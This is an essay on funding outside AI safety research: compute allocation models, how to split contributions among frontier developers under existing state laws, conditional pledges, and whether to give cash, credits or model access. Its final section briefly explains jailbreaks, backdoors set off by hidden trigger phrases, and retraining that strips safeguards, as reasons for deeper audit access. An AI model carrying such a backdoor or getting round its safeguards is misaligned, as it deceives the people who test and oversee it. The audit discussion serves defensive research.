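Moving compute to safety delays new models only if the compute comes from capability research. Starting from the 14.8 percent safety share, each percentage point taken from capability research delays them by about three days by the end. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. It also lengthens the time spent with each earlier model, but in the baseline the extra knowledge matters more, and a point taken from capability research cuts the danger 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

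The delay also makes customers wait longer for the best model and for the chips that become free when capability research is finished. If customers could use all of those chips at once, they would lose a lot of service by waiting, so taking compute from them would remove more danger per unit of service lost (0.084 units) than taking it from research (0.062). If they could use none of the chips, research would be the better source, at 0.111. The two sources would be equally good if customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after the research ends.

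Capability research should also give up more compute when the safety budget is large, since customers with little compute left suffer more from losing another chip. It should give up compute, too, when it already uses most of the total, because losing one percentage point of a large share barely slows it. In the baseline, if capability research gets more than 64 percent of compute, taking chips from it loses less value than taking them from customers, however many chips customers could use.

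Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. That conclusion holds only if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute spending. At least 66 percent goes to something other than paying customers and free use, but that includes safety research and employees' everyday use, so capability research alone could be above or below the threshold. The conclusion also depends on how quickly the value customers get from extra service levels off. If it levels off faster than a square root, the funding should come from research, and if more slowly, from service to customers.

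#### Safety work that also advances capability

So far, Gan has assumed that safety research has no effect on capability. Gan also tries a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. With safety held at 14.5 percent, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

The larger effect is on how much compute the developer can give to safety. Because the safety work brings better models sooner, customers lose less service than expected. A regulator who knew this could have moved more compute to safety for the same loss and lowered the chance of catastrophe by a further 5.4 percentage points. Gan finds that knowing whether safety work has this side effect is more valuable to a regulator than knowing how productive the work is, because productivity changes the size of the benefit but hardly changes what share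 of compute is best.

The result still depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If it is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, and the underlying danger is the same, even the best available rule, with its larger safety share, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9 percent at the starting shares to 96.8 percent.

#### What the percentages depend on

All of these results depend on assumptions, starting with the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is also the group's judgment, but Gan chose to apply it to a pause. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the 14.8 percent safety share would leave a 62.9 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 57.7 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the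 same share would reduce the risk to 16.3 percent, or 13.8 percent with early spending. With a starting risk of 5 percent, it would reduce the risk to 3.1 percent, or 2.6 percent with early spending.

Nobody has measured the learning function either. The model also has only one developer, which obeys the regulator perfectly, and it represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on any delay. The advice to spend early holds under most of the changes Gan tried, so it deserves more trust than any particular percentage.

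### How far apart the two models are

In both baselines, the spending removes about a quarter of the original risk, which falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent in Jones's and from 75 percent to 57.7 percent in Gan's. According to Jones, this reduction requires a year of American GDP, or about $31 trillion. In Gan's model, it requires about a tenth of one developer's compute for 18 months. If that developer started with Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 and doubled it every six months, the extra safety compute would cost very roughly $20 billion.

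A dollar therefore removes a fraction of the risk that is more than a thousand times larger in Gan's model than in Jones's. If three developers each had to spend $20 billion, the fraction would still be about five hundred times larger.

The answer depends on how effective research is assumed to be. With Jones's effectiveness and a 1 percent risk, society should spend nothing, but with Gan's it should spend the $20 billion. If losing control of AI were as bad for Americans as all of them dying, that sum would be worth spending to lower the chance by 0.0006 percentage points. Gan's inputs imply a reduction of 17 points, so the spending would be worthwhile even if research were ten thousand times less effective than that.

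People usually argue about the probability of catastrophe, where estimates from 1 to 75 percent differ by a factor of 75. They disagree far more about how much research can reduce the risk, or would if they wrote down their assumptions, so a calculation from the size of the risk can't yet show whether developers should contribute 1 percent or 30 percent. But it does show why it's useful to ask anyone who proposes a figure how much risk they think the last dollar removes.

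### From a total to the outsiders' part

Even a perfect estimate of the total would not be enough to determine how much a developer should contribute. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly against the danger but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests that a natural reading is that each national government would spend on behalf of its own citizens. Jones's calculation does not include developers, although Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

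The amount that developers owe to outsiders is a product of four numbers:

contribution = total × research part × developers' part × outsiders' part

The research part is needed because a country can also reduce the danger in other ways, such as preparing for engineered viruses. The developers' part is what they, rather than taxpayers, should pay. The outsiders' part goes to researchers the developers don't employ.

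Jones considers $100 billion a year easy to justify. Developers would contribute $2.5 billion a year to outside research if half of that total should go to research, developers should pay for half of the research, and outsiders should get a tenth of what developers pay. With 10, 20 and 5 percent instead, the contribution would be $100 million a year. Neither set of fractions is obviously unreasonable, and nobody has calculated any of them.

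Gan's model starts from the developer, so it avoids the first two fractions. But knowledge has the same effect in the model whoever produces it, so the developer could keep the whole safety share inside the company.

The marginal rule can help set the outsiders' share: a developer should move money from its own teams to outsiders until the last dollar does equal good in both places. Suppose each group's useful output grows with the square root of its funding, and in-house researchers produce three times as much as outsiders on the same budget. The best division is then in proportion to the squares of their productivity, as it is between the three uses of compute in one of Gan's formulas. In-house teams would get nine dollars for every dollar to outsiders, which leaves outsiders a tenth of the total. Outsiders would get half if the two groups were equally productive, and about 1 percent if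 in-house teams were ten times as productive.

These ratios are only illustrations, but they show why a large in-house advantage doesn't reduce the outsiders' share to zero. When a group has almost no funding, its first dollars pay for its best ideas. Including the value of independent checking would increase the outsiders' share further.

### How much outsiders can use

A contribution can't do much good if nobody can use it. Suppose 1,000 outside researchers could each make good use of $250,000 of compute a year, or $250 million in total. A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, would owe $650 million under a rule of 1 percent of revenue. This one company would be providing more than two and a half times the compute the researchers could use, and about 0.4 percent of its revenue would have been enough.

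A thousand is a generous number for now. By one rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and some of them presumably worked for developers. The same count found about 300 in 2022, so the field grew by about 26 percent a year. At that pace, it would reach 1,000 in 2027.

The figure of $250,000 is more than three times the $75,000 that OpenAI's 2023 graduate fellowships included for compute and other research costs. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $250,000 pays for about eleven chips running all year. That is plenty for studying a small open-weight model but far too little for training a model near the frontier.

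Researchers tend to design projects around the compute they can get, so it is hard to know how much more outsiders would use if they had it. The best evidence is the reported shortage of compute on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which suggests that some outside groups, though probably not all, could also use far more than $250,000 of compute per person.

The ceiling is less firm than the example suggests. The contribution could also pay for people. If each of the 1,000 researchers cost another $200,000 in salary and overheads, the total would be $450 million. A fund could also save what it didn't need in its first years, as long as it received money rather than chip time, which can't be saved.

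Increasing funding too fast is also risky. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) worried about what would happen if an institution suddenly spent $100 billion a year on the problem. The commenter said that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI already accuse others in the field of making it worse. Even with a tiny fraction of that sum, a fund that had to spend its money every year would end up supporting weak projects, or capability research labeled as safety work.

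But nobody is close to that problem today. Gifts announced since 2023 total roughly $27.5 million, about a ninth of what the 1,000 researchers in the example could use in one year. A rule could set the contribution well below 1 percent of revenue at first and raise it as the field grew, much as the AI Futures Project would phase in its safety minimum.

The limit may also rise faster than the number of researchers. If outside groups had automated researchers like those OpenAI set out to build in 2023, each person could direct far more compute than today, and $250,000 would look very small. But somebody would still have to check the results, and more chips wouldn't help an outside group that couldn't do that.

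## Dividing the burden among developers

Suppose a government requires frontier developers to contribute a combined $1 billion a year to outside safety research. That figure keeps the arithmetic simple, though it is more than twice what 1,000 outside researchers could use by the estimate above. The government must still decide how much each developer should pay.

The table compares three hypothetical developers. A sells AI services around the world and earns $60 billion a year. B does more than half as much research as A but has few customers so far. C is a small company with one specialised product. The table shows their figures, in billions of dollars except in the last row, and what each would pay, in millions of dollars, if the government divided the bill in proportion to each base.

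| Base | A | B | C | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 3 | 0.6 | 943 | 47 | 9 |
| Profit | 5 | Loss of 9 | 0.1 | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Research spending | 20 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 650 | 341 | 8 |
| Total compute | 25 | 10 | 0.3 | 708 | 283 | 8 |
| Research compute | 15 | 9 | 0.1 | 622 | 373 | 4 |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 744 | 248 | 7 |

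The total is always $1 billion, apart from rounding, but B's bill ranges from nothing to $373 million, an eighth of its revenue.

### Choosing a base

Revenue is the easiest base to check, because auditors already review it. It favours developers like B that do a lot of research and sell little. Deciding which revenue to count is harder. SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), combines a developer's revenue with that of its *affiliates*, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls or that shares its controller. This stops a developer from splitting itself up to look small. But if a government charged a percentage of that total, Google would pay on its advertising revenue as well as its AI revenue.

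A U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make AI companies give shares to a public fund. It uses a narrower measure, counting only receipts from AI businesses and again treating related companies as one. A search company could reduce the receipts counted by building its chatbot into the search page and booking the income as advertising.

Basing contributions on profit would exempt developers that are losing money, as Anthropic was in the first half of 2026. B would pay nothing, though it does more than a third of the three companies' research, and C would pay twice as much as it would if contributions were based on revenue. A developer can also lower its profit by renting more chips, so the rule would reward it for speeding up. Multinational companies can lower theirs in other ways, such as paying fees to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.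 In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, says it is broadly understood that the US corporate income tax isn't working for large multinationals.

Research spending includes salaries and data as well as chips. Publicly traded companies usually publish a figure for it, but they have some freedom to decide which employees count as researchers. Many governments give tax relief for research, so a regulator could compare the research spending a company reports to the safety fund with what it reports to the tax office.

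Total compute is also fairly easy to check, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out. A regulator could measure it in dollars or chips. If it used dollars, a developer that rented chips at short notice would owe more than a rival with the same chips on a long contract. Counting chips, weighted by speed, avoids this. A developer could still hide some of its compute by renting it abroad through another company. Total compute also includes the chips that serve customers, so a developer would owe more for offering the public a free chatbot.

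Basing the charge on research compute comes closest to charging for the work that makes models more dangerous, but research compute is the hardest base to check. If B passed off a third of its research compute as customer service, its bill would fall from $373 million to $284 million. The government would still collect $1 billion, so A would have to pay almost $90 million more. An advantage of fixing the total in advance is that it gives A a strong reason to watch B. If the government fixed the rate instead, the loss would fall on the research fund and A would have no such reason.

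*Training operations* are the calculations chips perform to train a model. Developers can estimate them from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $174 million. The count leaves out failed experiments and all the compute a developer uses to run finished models. It therefore favours developers that improve answers by letting their models reason for longer.

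Developers can also avoid training operations through *distillation*, training a small model on a larger model's answers. The first version of New York's frontier AI law tried to address this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model by its training operations alone and has no separate test for distilled ones.

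Some politicians and executives would rather tax the use of AI. Dario Amodei and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, have proposed a charge on *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A would pay almost all of it, because it has nearly all the customers. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that tokens are hard to count and that a tax can't work well if nobody can define its base. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so a developer could reduce its bill by making its tokens longer.

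For research on dangers that developers create, charging by total compute is probably the best compromise. B would pay a substantial amount, and the regulator wouldn't have to trust anyone's account of which chips were doing research. The main drawback is that developers would also be charged for compute used to serve customers, which is less of a problem at a rate of about 3 percent than at 25 percent.

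### Thresholds in existing laws

Legislators have already distinguished frontier developers from everyone else, though for other purposes. They use the number of training operations to judge whether a company's models are near the frontier, and revenue to judge whether the company can afford to comply.

| Law or bill | Training operations | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | No test |
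| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million, with affiliates |
| Illinois' SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million, with affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million, with affiliates |
| Sanders bill | At least 10²⁵ | More than $200 million from AI business |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's operations threshold is higher than the European Union's threshold for stricter requirements on general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois apply the two tests in sequence. A company that passes the operations test is a "frontier developer", and if it also passes the revenue test it is a "large frontier developer". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of California's obligations apply only to large frontier developers. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's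 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has nearly identical definitions. In the Sanders bill, the operations test applies to companies that develop, distribute or sell models. A company that runs AI data centres or makes AI chips would owe the tax even if it trained no models.

A and B meet every threshold in the table. C earns more than $500 million but has used only 3 × 10²⁵ training operations, so it would meet the thresholds in Europe and in the Sanders bill but not those in the three states.

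The thresholds are partly the result of bargaining. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists raising SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, but then switched to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this change narrowed the law's scope. A company that spent $9 billion on research compute and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the old definition but isn't under the new one. A government that copied the new definition for a contribution rule would therefore exempt the kind of developer whose research it might worry about most.

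The three states' revenue tests are also based on the previous calendar year. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic has could go from $400 million to several billion in a year and still owe nothing until January.

Fixed thresholds cover more companies as chips get cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will no longer be near the frontier. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The Sanders bill would have the Treasury adjust its operations threshold every year for such improvements. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust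 the definition of a covered developer and settled for an annual report with recommendations.

Revising a threshold needn't be difficult. American banks pay a government agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to insure their deposits, and the agency uses a different formula for small banks. In June 2026 it proposed raising the asset limit for small banks from $10 billion to $30 billion (Seay, 2026).

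### The jump at a threshold

Suppose a developer owes 1 percent of all its annual revenue once that revenue passes $500 million. At $499 million it owes nothing, and at $501 million it owes about $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $26 million in additional sales to be as well off as it was just below the threshold. A company approaching $500 million in December might reasonably delay some contracts until January to avoid the charge.

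The usual solution is to charge only the excess. At 1 percent of revenue above $500 million, a developer with $501 million owes $10,000.

| Revenue | 1% of all revenue | 1% of revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | 0 | 0 |
| $501 million | $5.01 million | $0.01 million |
| $600 million (C) | $6 million | $1 million |
| $3 billion (B) | $30 million | $25 million |
| $60 billion (A) | $600 million | $595 million |

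Charging the excess helps small developers a great deal and costs the fund very little, because nearly all the money comes from A. The government would need a rate of 1.61 percent instead of 1.57 to raise the full $1 billion this way.

The Sanders bill has a far bigger jump. When an AI company's yearly receipts pass $200 million, it must issue new shares until the government holds half of the company. If investors value the company at $4 billion, its existing owners lose $2 billion by crossing that threshold. A government that wanted to be paid in shares could avoid the jump by starting with a tiny fraction and raising it as the company grew.

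A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also gives developers a reason to stop a training run slightly early. Charging only for operations above the threshold would remove most of that incentive.

### Equal, proportional and rising shares

The simplest way to divide the billion is equally. Each developer would pay $333 million, which is 0.6 percent of A's revenue and more than half of C's. Equal shares can work for companies of similar size, but here they would drive C out of business.

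Proportional shares charge every developer the same percentage of the base. Illinois and New York have adopted this principle for a smaller expense, in laws that make large frontier developers cover the cost of administering them in "pro rata" shares. Neither law specifies what the shares should be proportional to. If A and B had to split a $10 million cost, B would pay $480,000 by revenue and $3.75 million by research compute. If the regulator took "pro rata" to mean an equal share for each company, B would pay $5 million. New York's financial regulator will presumably have to settle this, and its decision will be an early precedent for dividing any larger contribution.

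With rising rates, larger developers pay a higher percentage, as people with high incomes do in most countries. Suppose developers pay nothing on their first $500 million of revenue, one rate on revenue from there to $5 billion, and double that rate on anything more. Raising $1 billion would require rates of 0.85 and 1.71 percent. A would pay $978 million, B $21 million and C less than $1 million.

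If danger grows faster than compute, so that a developer with twice as many chips creates more than twice the risk, it should pay more than twice as much. This is a better case for rising rates than the usual one, which is that a rich company misses the money less. The usual argument is fairly weak for companies, since a richer company's shareholders may include pension funds for people of modest means, while a poorer one's may all be billionaires.

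### Shares by risk

Charging developers by the risk they impose would be more direct. Suppose independent assessors judge that B is twice as likely as A to cause a catastrophe, because its security is poor, and that C's risk is negligible. B would then owe $667 million and A $333 million.

This rule has an important advantage over the others, because B could lower its bill by improving its security. If the government charged by revenue, B would pay the same $47 million however careless it was. But the assessors would mostly be guessing, for the same reasons that a precise charge for harm is impossible, and with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, B would have a strong reason to dispute their guess. It might be better to start from a base that auditors can check and let the assessors raise or lower each bill by up to perhaps a fifth. B would still gain from being careful, and a bad guess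 would do limited damage.

### The airport rule

Economists have studied a similar problem at airports. When several airlines share a runway, it has to be long enough for the largest plane any of them flies, and smaller planes can then use it at no extra cost. One way to divide the cost of the runway is to split the cost of each stretch equally among the airlines that need it, so all of them pay for the first stretch but only those with the largest planes pay for the last. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, observes that people often come up with this rule themselves when they first hear the problem. It is also a standard way to divide the cost of irrigation ditches among ranchers.

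Safety research could have tiers of the same kind. Suppose $30 million a year pays for research that all three developers need, such as reliable tests of whether a model gives dangerous advice. Another $170 million pays for research that only matters for models above 10²⁶ operations, which A and B have trained. The last $800 million is for dangers that arise only in models as capable as A's. Then:

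- C pays a third of the first tier, which is $10 million.
- B pays the same $10 million plus half of the second tier, or $95 million in total.
- A pays $95 million plus all of the third tier, or $895 million.

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that the rule always gives the same answer as the *Shapley value*, a well-known method for dividing costs. A developer's Shapley value is the average amount it would pay, over every possible order, if the developers arrived one at a time and each paid whatever its arrival added to the cost. B arrives first in two of the six orders and pays $200 million for the first two tiers. In one order it arrives after C but before A, and pays $170 million for the second tier. In the other three it arrives after A, which has already paid for everything B needs, so B pays nothing. B's average is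 (200 + 200 + 170) ÷ 6 = $95 million.

The random order makes the division impartial, since no developer can claim that a rival should pay for the basic research merely because the rival came first.

#### Checking for subsidies

Thomson requires any acceptable rule to pass a "no-subsidy" test, under which no group of users pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. B and C need only the first two tiers, so together they should pay at most $200 million. If the government divided the bill by research compute, they would pay about $378 million, $178 million of it for research that only A's models require. If it divided the bill by revenue, they would pay $57 million, well under the limit.

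Splitting each tier equally is one of several rules that pass. The table shows the results of applying three others from Thomson's survey to the same tiers, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each tier equally among those who need it | 895 | 95 | 10 |
| Each pays for the tier it adds | 800 | 170 | 30 |
| In proportion to the cost of all that each needs | 813 | 163 | 24 |
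| Equal savings compared with paying alone, if possible | 900 | 100 | 0 |

Under the last rule, A and B each save $100 million. C can't save that much, because serving C alone would have cost only $30 million, so C pays nothing. The rules give different payments for B and C, but under all of them A pays between $800 million and $900 million, a much narrower range than the different bases gave.

This agreement depends entirely on the sizes of the tiers, which are invented. If the three tiers cost $300 million, $500 million and $200 million, splitting each equally among the developers it covers would charge A $550 million, B $350 million and C $100 million. C would then owe as much as it spends on all its research compute. A government using the airport rule would need someone to decide which research belongs in which tier, and each developer would argue that the expensive projects were only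 for its larger rivals.

The runway comparison also has limits, because research on A's models doesn't always help C the way a long runway helps a small plane. If C sells a model for diagnosing diseases, it may need studies that don't help A. The airport rule is therefore best for research that clearly builds up in layers, such as tests that every model needs before anyone studies the most capable ones. For other research, a share of total compute is simpler and doesn't require an argument about every project.

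### Hard cases

#### A research company with little revenue

Suppose B lost all its customers but carried on with its research. It would owe nothing if contributions were based on revenue, and $373 million if they were based on research compute. B could pay that without any income, because it is already spending $9 billion on research compute, presumably with investors' money. The contribution would equal about 4 percent of that spending, and B could pay in chip time if it were short of cash.

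A threshold based only on revenue would miss B. The government could instead cover any company that passes either a revenue test or a compute test. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used an either-or test to define a frontier model, as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in compute.

#### An open-weight developer

When a developer publishes its model's weights, other companies can run the model and keep the income, so the developer's revenue understates how widely people use its work. It would pay little if contributions were based on revenue, and the normal amount if they were based on compute. The published weights are also a valuable contribution to outside research, as the study of retrained Qwen models showed.

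Open-weight developers already give researchers access to their models by publishing the weights, which is a good argument for exempting them from any duty to provide access. It is a weaker argument for excusing them from paying for research. Researchers still need money for salaries and chips, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety training, which gives researchers more to study.

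New York and Illinois count both the original training and any later changes when they decide whether a model is a frontier model. If a start-up that adapts an open-weight model had to count the original training as its own, it might become a frontier developer after a week of work. New York's text seems to avoid this by defining a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power. A contribution rule should do the same, because counting the original training would deter small companies from adapting large open models. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they are doing academic research.

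#### A late entrant

Suppose a fourth company, D, enters the industry and trains models as large as B's. The other three have already paid for several years of research that D can read for free, and they may want D to pay a share of what they spent.

The airport rule can also be used to work out what a new developer owes. If D joins A, B and C, all four split the first tier, and A, B and D split the second. B and D then owe about $64 million each, C owes $7.5 million and A owes $864 million. If A, B and C had already paid the year's bill, D could pay its $64 million to them, with A and B each getting back $31 million and C $2.5 million.

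It is fair to ask this of D for the year it joins, but harder to justify charging it for earlier years. D wasn't creating any risk then, and letting another company read the research adds no cost. An entry fee that grew each year would also benefit A, which would face fewer competitors.

#### A foreign rival outside the rule

If A were based abroad and the law didn't apply to it, B and C would have to raise the whole billion. Split in proportion to revenue, B would owe $833 million and C $167 million, or 28 percent of what each earns. A fixed total is therefore dangerous when a large developer is missing. With a fixed rate of 1.57 percent, B and C would still pay $47 million and $9 million, and the fund would receive only $57 million.

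A government can reduce the problem by applying its rules to companies based on where their customers are. The three state laws already do something like this. Crowell & Moring interprets them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a company's headquarters doesn't determine whether New York's law applies.

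Sales to local customers are a convenient base for the contribution, because the government can charge a developer on what it sells in the country without inspecting its data centres abroad. Domestic and foreign companies then pay the same percentage on the same sales, which partly addresses the worry about handicapping domestic ones. This base leaves out foreign developers with no local customers, such as a military laboratory or a company that gives its model weights away. Including them would require an agreement between governments.

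#### A developer that already spends heavily on safety

Suppose A spends $1.5 billion a year on its own safety research and B spends $200 million. A may feel it has already paid. If the government divided the bill by research compute and subtracted every dollar of in-house safety spending, A would owe nothing, B would owe $173 million and C $4 million. The fund would get less than a fifth of its $1 billion. Full credit would also encourage relabeling, since A could save money by describing ordinary product testing as safety research.

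Giving no credit at all also has a drawback. It makes safety research slightly more expensive, because the research compute on which a developer is charged includes its safety work. The government can fix this by leaving safety compute out of the base. If all the in-house spending in the example went on compute, A's base would fall from $15 billion to $13.5 billion and B's from $9 billion to $8.8 billion. A's bill would then fall from $622 million to $603 million, and B's would rise from $373 million to $393 million. A would get modest recognition for its work, and the fund would still receive the full amount. The regulator would have to check what counts as safety compute, but A would save only about 2 cents for each dollar it falsely claimed, instead of the whole dollar.

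A government could also set two minimums, for instance by requiring developers to use 5 percent of their compute for safety and to give at least a tenth of that to outsiders. A would easily meet the larger requirement with its own staff, but would still have to give compute to outsiders to meet the smaller one. Two minimums suit the purpose of outside research better than any credit does.

### Pledges that bind only once rivals sign

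Developers could agree on a division without waiting for a government. The conditional commitments that AI Lab Watch recommends would address each developer's fear of paying while its rivals don't. In an earlier example, a safety finding cost $40 million to produce and was worth $30 million to each of three developers, so none of them would pay for it alone. Suppose each one pledges a third of the cost, about $13 million, on condition that the other two do the same. A developer can sign without risk because it owes nothing if the others refuse. It also can't get the finding for free by refusing, since nobody pays until all three have signed.

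The weakness is that any one developer can block the scheme. If two signatures were enough, two developers could pay $20 million each and still come out ahead, but each of the three would hope that the other two signed so that it could pay nothing. With many developers, a sensible compromise is to require signatures from most of the industry. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined.

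The choice of base also matters here. Suppose the pledge takes effect when developers with 90 percent of research compute have signed. A has 62 percent and B has 37, so both must sign, and C can't block the pledge. If the pledge used revenue instead, A would have 94 percent, so its signature alone would bring the pledge into force. A would then pay while B carried on as before.

AI Lab Watch also wants each developer to explain how the others could give it the assurance it needs. A press release is probably not enough after OpenAI's experience with its 20 percent compute pledge. The developers could sign identical contracts and leave them with a trustee, who would put them into force after receiving enough of them. An auditor could confirm the base used to calculate each company's contribution without showing it to the others. The contracts would need a deadline for coming into force, so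 that a company couldn't take credit for years for a promise that never took effect.

The developers would also have to plan for one of them leaving. If that ended everyone else's duty to contribute the same day, researchers could lose their chips halfway through a project. The developers could avoid this by agreeing to a year's notice and paying the first year in advance.

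## Money, compute, model access or data

Once a government has set a developer's share of the cost of outside safety research, the contribution could still take several forms. The developer may prefer to give credits for its own models, which can cost it much less than the equivalent in cash, while a researcher may prefer access to the internals of one of those models.

### Money

Researchers can divide cash among expenses as a project requires. Cash is also easy to value, since a $10 million grant costs the developer $10 million, less any tax relief.

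If the price of renting chips doubles before a grant arrives, the grant will pay for half as many. Anthropic protects itself with long contracts, which a university with a one-year grant would struggle to sign. Short grants also make hiring difficult, because few good researchers will leave a secure job for one that is funded for only a year. A group with $50 million but no access to closed models will study open-weight models, whether or not those are the most important ones to study.

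### Compute

A developer can give researchers credits to run its models, let them retrain those models, or lend them its chips.

*Inference credits* are prepaid use of a finished model. They suit experiments like Palisade's. Valuing credits at list price, as a developer naturally will, can overstate what they cost the developer. If serving a customer costs 40 percent of the price, a developer with spare chips can give away $10 million of credits at a cost of $4 million.

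The real percentage may be lower. Anthropic spent at most about 15 percent of its revenue on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the compute for the same credits would cost about $1.5 million.

Giving researchers free credits costs a developer more when it has more customers than it can serve. Suppose the credits would sell for $10 million and cost $4 million to serve. If all of them displace paying customers, the developer loses $10 million in revenue, and its serving costs don't change because it would have spent the $4 million on those customers anyway. If only half the credits displace customers, it loses $5 million in revenue and spends an extra $2 million on serving, for a total of $7 million.

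| What happens to $10 million of credits | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| It has spare chips, and researchers use 60% of the credits | $2.4 million |
| It has spare chips, and researchers use all the credits | $4 million |
| Half the credits displace customers paying full price | $7 million |
| All the credits displace customers with a 30% discount | $7 million |
| All the credits displace customers paying full price | $10 million |

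Anthropic is short of capacity, so its credits probably cost it far more than 15 percent of their list price. The cost could exceed the list price if the customers it turned away moved permanently to a rival.

A rule that counted credits at list price would overstate their cost to developers with idle chips. It would also let a developer inflate its contribution by raising the price of a model that few people buy. Counting credits at the average price customers pay would prevent that inflation, but would still overstate the cost when chips are idle.

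Requiring cash and letting researchers buy what they want is simpler. If they spent a $10 million contribution entirely on the developer's own models, and the developer had spare chips, it would get its money back and spend $4 million serving the models, the same as if it had given credits. But researchers could also use cash to pay for a rival's model or hire a statistician, so a developer that insists on giving credits is mainly preventing them from spending the money elsewhere.

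*Fine-tuning access* lets researchers retrain a model on their own examples without seeing its weights, as the Betley team did with GPT-4o. The developer bears the cost of the training run and of keeping the altered model available, as well as the risk that retraining can remove the model's safeguards. Screening the uploaded examples may block experiments that safety researchers need, since someone studying how a model turns malicious may have to train it on bad behaviour.

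With *chips*, researchers can train their own models or study the internals of open-weight ones. A thousand chips for a month comes to 720,000 chip-hours, worth $1.8 million at $2.50 an hour. That is enough for about 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter rules. Spread over a year, the same chip-hours would amount to only 82 chips, and the researchers would wait a year for their model. A developer could also lend out its oldest chips, or interrupt the work whenever customer demand rose. A developer that promises chips therefore has to specify how fast they are, how many will run together and when researchers can use them.

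### Model access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of a model an outsider can see and change. The paper is about evaluators who test models before release, but researchers with slower projects need many of the same tools.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
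| Public product | The released model with its safeguards | Finding faults that customers could also meet |
| Black-box | Answers from an unreleased model, sometimes with its full reasoning or without its safeguards | Measuring what the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Grey-box | The probabilities behind each answer, some internal activity, retraining on chosen examples | Estimating rare behaviour and drawing out hidden behaviour |
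| White-box | All internal activity, with the ability to change it | Tracing behaviour to its causes inside the model |

If the public version of a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a researcher can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it. The researcher can find out by testing a version that wasn't trained to refuse. It also helps to see the full text of the model's reasoning, which Palisade couldn't get from OpenAI.

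Testers who can only question a model and read its answers still miss a lot. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that this "black-box" access is "insufficient for rigorous AI audits". Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, write that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A backdoor set off by a five-word phrase, for example, is hard to find because a tester with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 3 × 10²³ phrases to try.

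Grey-box access helps with behaviour that is rare but not hidden behind a trigger. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who only sees answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of text can calculate the chance of that answer directly. (The model could phrase the same advice in many other ways, so some sampling is still necessary.)

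White-box access allows experiments like the one Soligo, Turner and colleagues ran on Qwen. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which changing a model's internals exposed dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. But much of this evidence comes from open-weight models, so it is less clear how much white-box access would reveal about frontier models.

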